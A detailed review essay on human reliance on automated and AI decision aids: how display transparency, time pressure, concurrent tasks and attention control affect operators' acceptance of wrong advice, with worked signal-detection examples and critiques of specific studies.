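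The operator has to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles differ in travel time, ease of detection and fuel use. Lower scores are better on all three, and their weights vary by mission. A mission with weights of 80%, 10% and 10% is easy because one score practically decides the choice, while weights of 40%, 40% and 20% require more thought. Symbols on a map mark conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's scores only if they are on its route.

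An automated aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. It is right on 80% of missions, and participants know that it is very reliable but not perfect. They have up to 30 seconds to choose, and then find out whether they and the Recommender were right.

With low transparency, participants see how much weight the Recommender gives each of the three scores. With high transparency, they also see which vehicle it rates better on each score, and a bar graph of how it calculated the scores. The graph includes a symbol for every condition the Recommender used and the amount it added or subtracted.

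Suppose travel time has a weight of 80%. Vehicle 1 has a time score of 20 and vehicle 2 has 24, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 8. Vehicle 1's true score is therefore 28, which makes vehicle 2 the better choice. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, it will propose vehicle 1. The high-transparency graph shows a score of 20 for vehicle 1, with a green border to mark it as better and no rain symbol. An operator who compares the graph with the map can see that the rain is missing. With low transparency, the operator has to add up the scores to find the mistake.

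When the Recommender's advice is wrong, it is always because it missed a condition, miscalculated a condition's effect, or both. It also makes these errors on 10% of the missions where its advice is right, but they are too small to change the answer. This stops participants from doing well by choosing Plan B whenever they spot a mistake.

The 2025 paper contains two new experiments, which mainly tested whether operators should choose the level of transparency themselves. Both also compared fixed low and high transparency. In the first, participants had six seconds to look over each mission before the advice appeared, and low- and high-transparency missions were mixed together. The second had no preview and kept the two kinds of mission in separate blocks.

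Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these with four earlier experiments, including one that varied time pressure. The table compares high transparency with low.

| | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) | All experiments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher (0.92 against 0.88) | Higher | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
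| Sensitivity | No clear difference | No clear difference overall | Higher |
| Lean towards agreeing | Stronger | No clear difference | Stronger |
| Time for a correct decision | No clear difference | Shorter | Shorter |
| Perceived workload | Not compared | No clear difference | Lower |

Participants also trusted the Recommender more and found it more usable with high transparency in the combined analysis.

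The benefit of transparency seems to depend on practice. In the second experiment, people with high transparency in the last block were faster and had higher sensitivity than those with low transparency, but there was no such difference in the first block. Operators may need time to learn how to read a detailed display. The students were still improving when the experiment ended, so trained operators might benefit more or use the display differently.

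The combined analysis includes the researchers' own disappointing results, which makes it more credible. But it draws on one research group and one kind of task, and it seems to leave out some less favourable evidence. Sensitivity was higher with high transparency in all four earlier experiments, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes another vehicle experiment (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) in which transparency lowered both sensitivity and the correct rejection rate.

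### More agreement, but no more errors caught

Sensitivity rose in the combined analysis even though operators didn't reject more of the wrong advice, because a higher hit rate alone is enough to raise sensitivity.

Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right and the operator rejects 70% of the wrong ones at either level of transparency. The hit rates from the first experiment then give these results.

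| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Good recommendations rejected (of 80) | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.70 | 1.93 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.33 | −0.44 |

The operator makes about a fifth fewer mistakes with high transparency, but only because they accept more good advice. If the response bias had stayed at −0.33, the same rise in sensitivity would have raised the hit rate to about 0.90 and the correct rejection rate to about 0.74. The operator's stronger tendency to agree cancels the improvement in catching errors that the higher sensitivity would have produced.

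This matters for safety because organisations often keep a person in charge to catch the system's mistakes. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the total harm in the example falls by less than 5%. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy, decision time or the operators' opinions would see a clear improvement, and might then relax other safeguards, believing that its operators catch more errors than before.

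Leaning somewhat towards agreeing with the AI is still sensible when most of its advice is right. In the example, a response bias of −0.44 is best for the operator with high transparency if misuse is about 1.7 times as harmful as disuse. If misuse is more harmful than that, the operator should lean less towards agreeing.

Some human factors researchers had hoped that transparency would help most when automation fails. Slides published by NASA present their reasoning as the "lumberjack analogy", according to which the more an automated system does, the more it helps when it is right and the more harm follows when it is wrong, just as a taller tree falls harder. They argue that transparency reduces this harm by supporting situation awareness. Sargent and colleagues' figures for failure recovery give this argument some support, but the vehicle experiments give it very little.

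One possible reason is that the bar graph shows the Recommender's own calculation, so it appears to support Plan A even when Plan A is wrong. An operator who reads only the graph will nearly always find a reason to agree. To find an error, the vehicle operator has to compare the graph with the map. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants could see the error from the path alone, because it went through a wall.

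Seeing an AI system's reasoning can also lead people to check its advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could give up a small part of their pay to verify the advice with a calculator. Those with a more transparent aid used the calculator less and were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues consider the reduced checking a benefit because it did not make decisions worse. That is reasonable as long as the display contains the evidence that the check would have produced.

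Telling people to be more careful may not be enough. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another vehicle experiment, participants whose trust in the aid was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. High transparency improved accuracy, but the message didn't. *Deciphering automation transparency* points out that earlier experiments had given people the extra information together with a recommendation, which could itself encourage automation bias.

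People sometimes reject more wrong advice when they can see the reasoning. Gegoff and colleagues compared vehicle aids that were right 65% and 90% of the time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice only when they used the less reliable aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the highly reliable aid may not have examined the extra information closely enough, which fits the cost-benefit account of checking. Transparency may therefore help people least in catching errors made by highly reliable systems.

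Finally, some errors don't show up in the reasoning at all. Short ran two experiments in which 208 and 163 people used an automated snow forecast to decide whether to close a school. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable, and some people could also see the raw data. In the first experiment, the forecasts went wrong because snowfall is hard to predict. The data supported even the wrong forecasts, so people who accepted them were not necessarily careless. In the second, the algorithm miscalculated, so the data could reveal the mistake. Seeing the data appeared to help more when the forecasts were less reliable, but this was only a trend.

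## What does overload do to the use of AI advice, and does transparency protect against it?

In most of the experiments in the previous section, participants had one job and reasonable time to do it. Other researchers have shortened the time for each decision, interrupted people, made the task harder or added a second task. Most of these researchers didn't vary transparency, so their results show only the effect of load on its own.

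### Time pressure and agreement

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 experts do this for 20 images, first without help and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a time limit.

The researchers compared three numbers for each image: the expert's unaided estimate (*I*), the AI's estimate (*A*) and the expert's final estimate (*F*). They calculated reliance on the AI as

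|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *I*| + |*F* − *A*|)

A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. For example, an expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% gets a score of 0.5.

Average reliance was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one (p = .017). In the example, this would move the final estimate from 49.6% to 50.8%, so the effect on a typical case is small.

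Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct estimate. The rate was about 7%, and time pressure did not raise it. But the resulting estimates were further from the truth when time was short, which counting errors alone would not have shown.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure can be reasonable. Suppose the expert and the AI each have a typical error of 10 percentage points, and their errors are unrelated. The best combined estimate then gives them equal weight. If a time limit raises the expert's typical error to 11 points, the best weight for the AI becomes 11²/(11² + 10²), or about 0.55. An increase like the one in the experiment could therefore mean that people correctly judged their hurried estimates to be less accurate. Relying more on the AI still does harm whenever the AI is badly wrong, unless the expert can tell which of its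 estimates to distrust.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. Experts with more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on it less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect of time pressure is. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, with people relying on automation more in some studies and less in others. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance as robust, and uses this effect to test a new measure of reliance on AI. In the study, 40 people had either one or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. A valid measure should give higher scores to the people with one hour. Because this test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, it can't provide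 independent evidence for that effect.

Some of the disagreement may come from when people see the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, summarises two experiments. In one, people were more likely to give up their initial decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In the other, people under time pressure responded faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation before deciding than when they saw it afterwards.

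People in a hurry may simply keep the first answer they have. If so, time pressure would increase reliance on the AI when its answer comes first and reduce it when people have already made up their own minds. The pathology result fits this explanation because the experts had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that gave its opinion immediately with one that took longer. Seventeen people watched a virtual drone flight and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. They had about 2.5 seconds for each object, and poor visibility kept the workload high throughout.

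| | Fast, less accurate AI | Slow, more accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues attribute the result for the fast AI to "blind compliance", but if people had followed every wrong cue, their accuracy on those cues would have been close to zero. If they followed some wrong cues blindly and otherwise did as well as when the AI was right, they would have followed about 42% of the fast AI's wrong cues and 32% of the slow AI's. The true shares are probably lower, because correct cues presumably helped people reach 87.1% and 90.3% accuracy when the AI was right.

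The difference between the two systems may still come from timing, since people had already had a chance to look for themselves when they saw the slow AI's opinion. However, the systems also differed in accuracy. The experiment also had no low-workload condition, so it can't show how much of the compliance was due to load.

A US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) study found that aviators complied with automation more when their cognitive workload was higher. Their general trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. Each 10% increase in automation use was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but aviators who used it more did not report a lower workload.

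### A reliable aid can hide the effect of time pressure

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable automated aid. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in the first experiment and between blocks of trials in the second. The researchers used participants' mouse movements to follow their search.

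High time pressure lowered participants' sensitivity only when they worked without the aid. Participants searched less when they had the aid and when they had less time, so they seem to have followed the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly. At both levels of time pressure, participants with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

A person can make the results of a good aid worse. Suppose, for example, an aid judges 95 of 100 images correctly and its operator sometimes overrides it.

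| | Ample time | Time pressure | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations overridden (of 95) | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 5) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 88 | 89 | 95 |
| Harm if misuse is ten times as bad as disuse | 30 | 47 | 50 |

With two possible answers, overriding the aid improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Here, 3 of 13 are right with ample time and 1 of 8 under time pressure. Accuracy rises slightly under time pressure because the operator overrides the aid less often, and the aid is usually right.

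In the last row, each disuse counts as one unit of harm and each misuse as ten. An operator with ample time cuts the harm from 50 to 30, but an operator under time pressure cuts it only to 47. The accuracy figures don't show this loss of protection.

Rieger and Manzey's results are therefore encouraging about average outcomes when people use a reliable aid under pressure. But the results don't show that people under pressure can still catch the aid's errors, and the reduced searching suggests that people would catch fewer.

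### Interruptions, complexity and high stakes

Load doesn't always make people rely more on automated advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students in their last two years of training prescribed medicines for nine clinical scenarios. The decision support was conventional software that issued alerts. Interruptions and task complexity had no effect on automation bias.

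When the support was wrong, participants made more omission errors, missing problems that the software had failed to flag. The increase ranged from 24.5% to 33.3% across levels of complexity and interruption. They also made commission errors, acting on incorrect output, in 52% to 66% of cases.

These error rates are high even at the bottom of each range. One possible explanation is that many students weren't checking the software's advice in any condition, so interruptions had few checks to disrupt. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* that participants verified prescriptions less whenever they had decision support, which gives this idea some support. The interruptions may also have been too mild to overload anyone.

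High workload can even go with better checking. In the vehicle experiment by Loft and colleagues, a mistake could lose participants more money on some missions than on others. On the high-risk missions, they checked the aid's advice more often, rejected more of its wrong recommendations and reported a higher workload. The extra checking probably caused the extra workload, but a researcher who compared only workload ratings with errors might conclude that being busy makes people more careful.

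Researchers sometimes offer overload as an explanation without showing that it occurred. In truss-bridge design tests, teams with AI help at first did better than teams without it, but later did no better or even worse. Strong teams in particular did worse with AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* attributes this to cognitive overload and misplaced confidence but reports no measure of workload, so the overload is best treated as an inference from the teams' performance. Strong teams may also have done worse without being overloaded, simply because the AI's suggestions were worse than their own ideas.

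### Time pressure and transparency together

A transparent display can help a busy operator without protecting the operator from the effects of load. If the effects of opacity and load add together, operators perform better with a transparent system than with an opaque one at both low and high load, but high load reduces their performance by the same amount with either system.

Transparency protects against load only if load does less damage with the transparent system than with the opaque one. This is equivalent to opacity and load together doing more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If they do less than the sum, as in the two-step model, load does more damage with the transparent system.

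In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants in the vehicle task either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With less time, participants used the aid's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy and raised trust and perceived usability, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

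This result fits the view that the effects of opacity and overload add together, or combine to less than their sum. It counts against the deadline model, which predicts the opposite at these time limits because, in that model, 12 seconds is enough to check a transparent system but not an opaque one.

The model may be wrong about how long the transparent check takes. To find a mistake in the vehicle task, operators have to compare the bar graphs with the symbols on the map, and on difficult missions they have to do this for more than one score. Some of these checks may take more than 12 seconds even with the best display. On an easy mission, where a single score practically decides the answer, 12 seconds may be plenty. An average over easy and difficult missions could then hide a benefit that exists only on the easy ones. Researchers could test this by measuring how long each kind of check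 takes before choosing the time limits. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure can affect how people process the information in a highly transparent display.

Transparency also made participants more inclined to agree with the aid. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the gain in sensitivity came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice, as in the vehicle experiments without time pressure. If load also makes people more inclined to agree, as it seems to have in the pathology and aviator studies, errors could get through without changing the overall results much.

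The operator in the previous section's example had high transparency, a sensitivity of 1.93 and a response bias of −0.44. Suppose load lowers sensitivity to 1.60 and strengthens the bias to −0.60.

| | Normal load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Overall accuracy when 80% of advice is right | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The operator accepts as much good advice as before, and overall accuracy falls by only about three percentage points. But the operator now accepts 8.4 of every 20 wrong recommendations instead of 6, a 40% increase. No experiment has yet shown that load and transparency combine in this way, but if they did, the effect would be barely visible in a study that reported only accuracy.

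### A second task

People working to a short deadline can still concentrate on one decision, but a second task takes some of their attention, and they have to remember where they were when they return to the first. Transparency might therefore protect against one kind of load and not the other, for example by making it easier to resume an interrupted check.

Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) added a concurrent task with no automated support to the vehicle task. They report that the extra task made participants' decisions less accurate and that transparency did not offset this loss. As with time pressure, participants with higher transparency were more inclined to agree with the aid, and they benefited mainly from accepting correct advice.

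The failure to find protection also counts against opacity and overload doing more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. But it doesn't show whether the harms simply add up, so that transparency helps as much under load as without it, or come to less than the sum, so that transparency helps less under load. Telling these apart would require comparing the gain from transparency with and without the second task.

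The two experiments agree, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on one kind of load. But they share a research group, a task and a similar display, so any weakness in that display would affect both. Someone whom three bar graphs don't protect might still benefit from a single sentence pointing out the missing rain.

### Differences in attention control

Attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions, varies from person to person. This variation gives researchers another way to study how limited capacity affects the use of transparent displays.

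*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants did a vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency helped participants with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but it did not benefit those with lower attention control.

If having low attention control is like being overloaded, then opacity and overload together do less harm than the sum of their separate harms, because transparency helps only people with capacity to spare. The deadline model predicts the opposite, that transparency should most benefit the people who struggle most without help.

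But attention control is a lasting trait, so having little of it isn't the same as being overloaded. People with higher scores may also learn faster, try harder or understand graphs better, and any of these could explain why they got more out of the display. The researchers could randomly assign the level of transparency but not attention control. To show that spare capacity is the reason, an experimenter would have to give people with high attention control a second task demanding enough to use up that capacity and see whether their benefit from transparency disappears.

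The result may also help to explain why the average benefit varies so much between experiments. Suppose that transparency raises accuracy by ten percentage points for people with high attention control and does nothing for the rest. The average gain would be seven points in a group where 70% have high attention control and three points in a group where 30% do, although each person would gain either ten points or none. A designer who tested the display only on the first group could overestimate how much it would help tired or busy operators, if those operators process information like people with low attention control.

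The table compares the findings of the three studies with the possible ways of combining opacity and load.

| Study | Limit on capacity | Finding on transparency | Simple addition | Worse than the sum | Milder than the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 seconds instead of 25 | Helped overall but did not reduce the harm from time pressure | Fits | Counts against | Fits |
| Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft | Concurrent task | Did not offset the cost of the task | Fits | Counts against | Fits |
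| *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* | Low attention control | Helped only people with higher attention control | Counts against | Counts against | Fits, if low attention control resembles load |

Only a milder combination fits all three studies, but the attention control study is the only evidence for preferring it to simple addition.

### How much a null interaction can show

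An interaction between transparency and load means the benefit of transparency changes with load. If a study finds no statistically significant interaction, the benefit may be the same at both load levels, or the study may have been too small to detect the change.

Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting a typical effect of transparency, which they put at 0.43 standard deviations. To test for an interaction, a researcher has to measure this effect under both low and high load and subtract one from the other, so the difference includes the uncertainty in both measurements.

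If a study measured each effect as precisely as in that calculation, and the errors in the two measurements were unrelated, its chance of detecting an interaction would be as follows.

| Effect under low load | Effect under high load | Chance of detection with 73 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.215 (half as large) | 25% | About 340 |
| 0.43 | 0 | 74% | About 85 |

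A study of this size would usually miss a halving of transparency's benefit under load, and could easily miss an increase of half. Even if the measured benefit were 0.43 at both levels of load, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would run from about −0.33 to 0.33, so transparency could still be more than twice as helpful at one level as at the other.

Measuring how many errors people catch is harder still. In the two 2025 experiments, each participant completed 50 missions at each fixed level of transparency, ten of them with wrong recommendations. If a participant's true catch rate is 70%, the measured rate will have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Splitting the same missions between two levels of load would have left each participant with only five errors per condition and raised the standard error to about 20 points. Adding missions would have been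 difficult because the sessions already lasted two and a half hours.

The choice of measure can also determine whether transparency and load appear to interact. Suppose transparency raises sensitivity from 2.5 to 3.0 under low load and from 1.5 to 2.0 under high load. The gain is 0.5 in both cases, so there is no interaction in sensitivity. But for an operator with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, accuracy rises from 89.4% to 93.3% under low load (3.9 points) and from 77.3% to 84.1% under high load (6.8 points). By this measure, transparency helps more when the operator is busy. Anyone who claims that transparency does or doesn't protect against load therefore needs to name the measure.

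Even a very large study with this task would leave some doubts about real operators. Tatasciore and colleagues say that the task has less complex information and less multitasking than real vehicle management. Operators with more practice than the students had might also learn which part of the graph to check first, and so be able to use it within 12 seconds. Transparency could then protect them from time pressure even though it doesn't protect beginners.

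Expertise could also make the extra display less useful, if experts can already spot errors from the map alone.

The amount of load matters too. A twelve-second limit reduced accuracy in the vehicle task, but participants could still benefit from transparency overall. The effects of load and transparency can't stay additive at every level of load, because a display can't help people who have no time to read it.

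## Can transparency itself cause overload?

People need time and attention to read a display, so a more transparent one could overload an operator who would otherwise have coped. Most of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found no rise in workload, but a newer experiment with military pilots reported a large increase.

### A display about automation in a simulated cockpit

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: pressing a button within five seconds whenever a light came on, changing the radio settings when they heard their own call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and keeping two draining fuel tanks near a set level.

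The simulator had adaptive automation, which takes over tasks or hands them back according to the aviator's estimated workload. The system estimated workload from a model of how much the current tasks interfere with each other, not from sensors on the aviator's body. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system picked the task whose automation was expected to reduce workload the most. The automation did most tasks about as well as a novice, with a target score of 80 out of 100.

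Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two handoff methods. The opaque display had only a switch for each task. The transparent display added a panel showing the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds for turning automation on or off. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest handing over a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handoffs, the system moved the tasks itself and the aviator couldn't refuse.

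The panel could show an aviator why the system was about to take over the radio, but not which frequency to select or which fuel pump had failed. That made it very different from an explanation of a recommendation, and it could help with the four tasks only by giving some warning of a handoff. Aviators could also use the panel to adjust how the system made its decisions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of having one more thing to control.

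Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35, a large effect) and that the opaque display gave better comprehension and projection. They rank the opaque display with voluntary handoffs as the best combination and the transparent display with forced handoffs as the worst. They recommend using opaque displays by default and showing more information only in training, in quieter phases of flight or when the pilot asks for it.

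### Why the workload result is uncertain

The average scores in the same report don't fit these conclusions well. The table lists the main averages, with the task scores reversed back so that higher means better performance.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Light monitoring | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
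| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Fuel | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| NASA-TLX workload rating | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (SAGAT) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The main workload result combines ten measures, including task scores, workload ratings, pupil size and heart rhythm. Vogl and colleagues first reduced these to seven statistical components. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so a difference in the combined result shows that the two displays had different effects, but not necessarily that one caused more workload.

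When Vogl and colleagues tested the ten measures one at a time, only multitasking efficiency and light monitoring differed significantly between the displays. The researchers write that the transparent display made both worse, but by their own scoring rule both averages were better with it.

The difference in light monitoring is also tiny. Vogl et al. (2024), who describe the test battery, calculate this score as the share of the allowed time that the person did not use. If the aviators' scores followed the same formula, the average difference of 2.3 points is about a tenth of a second. The difference in multitasking efficiency is much larger, but Vogl et al. were still validating a multitasking measure for the battery in 2024.

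The aviators didn't report a higher workload with the transparent display. Their NASA-TLX scores averaged 61.0 with it and 61.4 without it (p = .765), and the workload ratings they gave every 30 seconds during the task didn't differ significantly either. With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest increase, but the ratings don't suggest a large one.

The claim about projection has a similar problem. Projection scores averaged 0.63 with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one. An analysis that weighted the awareness measures to tell the two displays apart also linked better projection to the transparent display, and Vogl and colleagues write in their closing section that transparency supported projection. The mistake is therefore more likely to be in the headline than in the table. Comprehension, however, was indeed better with the opaque display (0.78 against 0.70,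 p = .006).

If the averages are right, it is also hard to see why the opaque display with voluntary handoffs ranks first. The transparent display with voluntary handoffs scored better on multitasking, radio and projection, and only slightly worse on fuel and comprehension.

According to the researchers, workload was highest when aviators had the panel and also had to decide on each handoff. When they had the panel but handoffs were forced, workload was about the same as with the opaque display. The panel may have been a burden only when it came with extra decisions.

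The experiment is therefore weak evidence that transparency raises workload, although it suggests that information about automation can reduce understanding of something else. The researchers could settle the conflict by rechecking the direction of each measure in the raw data.

Vogl and colleagues list other limitations. The sample was small and had few mid-career aviators, the study tested only two levels of transparency and two handoff methods, and the sessions were too short to show how trust develops. The simulator also lacked the complexity, stress and stakes of a real mission.

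### Voluntary and forced handoffs

The handoff results are clearer. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones (p < .001), and the radio score averaged 69 and 44, respectively. The handoff method had no significant effect on the combined workload measure.

Part of the gain in comprehension may come from the choice of questions. One was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who make the handoffs themselves are more likely to remember that. Aviators with voluntary handoffs did slightly worse on perception questions, such as which lights were on (0.56 against 0.64, p = .020). Deciding on handoffs may have taken some attention away from the instruments.

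Aviators also watched the fuel task less while it was automated if they had handed it over themselves. It took up about 13% of their viewing time after voluntary handoffs and 26% after forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, although the aviators' own trust ratings didn't differ significantly.

If an operator keeps monitoring a task after automation takes it over, the handoff frees less attention than the system's workload model assumes. But some monitoring is sensible when the automation performs like a novice.

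### A small detail that encouraged complacency

Added information can do harm even when it is brief. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with RoboLeader, the convoy planning aid, on how the aid's reasoning and the operator's other information together affect complacency. The researchers measured complacency partly by how often people accepted wrong recommendations.

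In the first experiment, participants had information only about the convoy's current route. Giving them the aid's reason for a change made them less complacent. But when the message also included a detail that made the situation ambiguous, complacency rose again, performance fell, and participants' trust matched the aid's reliability less well.

The longest RoboLeader message added the time at which the aid had received its information. Suppose the aid recommends leaving the current route because of fog reported 20 minutes ago. The operator can see from the timestamp that the fog may have cleared, but has no way to check. Accepting the recommendation is an easy way to stop thinking about it.

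In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested alternative route. The aid's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and individual differences seemed to matter more. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may reduce some of the harm from ambiguous reasoning.

If the amount of information had caused the complacency in the first experiment, adding facts about another route should have made it worse. This comparison is inconclusive because it is between two separate experiments. Complacency is also not the same as overload, since people with plenty of time may accept everything because they don't know what to make of the evidence.

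### Explanations of machine learning outputs

Explanations of machine learning outputs affect workload differently depending on what people can do with them. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) studied Bayesian optimisation in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*. This method searches for a machine's best settings by trying some, updating a model of how settings affect the result, and using the model to choose what to try next.

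In their online experiment, 213 people adjusted a virtual egg cooker to make a perfect soft-boiled egg. The AI recommended a value for each of six settings, but some values were slightly wrong. Participants had five attempts per egg and learned after each one whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked. They cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one, which was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

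With explanations, participants cooked 54% of the eggs perfectly, up from 29% before. Their average ratings fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100 for mental demand and from 64.3 to 57.7 for effort.

These explanations left participants with much less to work out. For an ostrich egg, for example, they learned that they should leave one setting alone and look for three others within narrow ranges. The sliders allowed egg temperatures from 0 to 35 degrees, but the explanation narrowed this to between 32 and 34. Together, the three ranges covered only about one in 3,150 possible combinations. Such an explanation is closer to better advice than to a reason for the original advice, so the result doesn't show that reasons alone make work easier.

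Another problem is that every participant had the condition with explanations second. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs so that participants couldn't reuse an earlier answer, but participants may still have become used to the sliders and the feedback. They may also have rated the work as less demanding because they were succeeding more often.

The overall NASA-TLX score didn't change significantly, perhaps because of how the researchers calculated it. Ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration fell by about 20 points in total, while participants' ratings of their own performance improved by 17. If the researchers averaged the six scales without reversing the performance rating, that improvement would have counted as extra workload and cancelled most of the fall.

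Explanations had less effect in a medical experiment. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 81% of the time. The clinicians first saw only the AI's diagnosis. The researchers then added, in stages, the probability of each possible diagnosis, the tumour's suspected location, and the AI's confidence in different parts of that location.

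Mental demand didn't change significantly at any stage, and all three averages were slightly lower than with the diagnosis alone. Rezaeian and colleagues nevertheless write that the most detailed version increased mental demand, but the average was only a little higher than in the stage before.

Stress rose significantly only when the AI started marking the tumour's location (by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, p = .015). If the extra information had caused this, we would expect stress to stay at least as high when the clinicians got even more detail, but the increase shrank to 0.21 and was no longer significant. The clinicians also all went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the ratings. With six comparisons across the two ratings, a p-value of .015 is not very strong evidence.

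Information about an AI's confidence can make people work harder in a useful way. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people approve or reject loan applications, most of them with help from an AI. Participants relied on the AI more and rated the decisions less difficult when its confidence was high, and they reported a higher load when it was low. The clinicians in the ultrasound experiment also took longer over images for which the AI had low confidence.

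The lower load did not indicate better decisions. Each participant judged eight loans, and the AI's advice was right on three of the four low-confidence loans but only two of the four high-confidence ones. High confidence therefore made people more willing to follow advice that was no better than chance. The researchers had deliberately included many errors to test whether people would rely on the AI too much.

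The loans on which the AI was less confident may also have been harder to judge, since an AI is often less confident about cases that people find hard. One group of participants judged the same loans without AI. If this group also found the low-confidence loans harder, the extra load came at least partly from the loans themselves.

Cau and Spano also tested counterfactual explanations, which show changes to an application that would lead the AI to a different decision. Participants found them harder to understand than other explanations, yet reported a lower load with them when the AI was right. A designer who only asked people which explanation was easiest to understand could choose one that takes more effort to use.

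### When people miss errors outside the explanation

Showing people more of how a model works could make them miss even large errors if they spend their time on the model instead of the case. Suppose a loan officer has 15 seconds to decide on an application that lists an income with an extra zero. Reading the application carefully takes 10 seconds and would expose the mistake. If the officer first spends 8 seconds on a chart of how much each fact contributed to the AI's decision, only 7 seconds remain for the application. The chart may even make the wrong income look like a good reason to approve the loan.

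The officer might not feel overloaded, because they spent all 15 seconds on what seemed like a thorough check. Workload ratings could then stay the same while errors get through. Something like this may have happened in the third nuclear control room study, where crews with two extra displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant.

### Four ways to reconcile the results

Transparency seems to have reduced workload in some experiments and increased it in others. The differences could come from how relevant the information is to the decision, where it appears, how much text there is, or how much spare capacity the operator has. Experimenters have tested spare capacity directly and compared explanation formats. In the experiments discussed so far, relevance and position changed only along with other factors.

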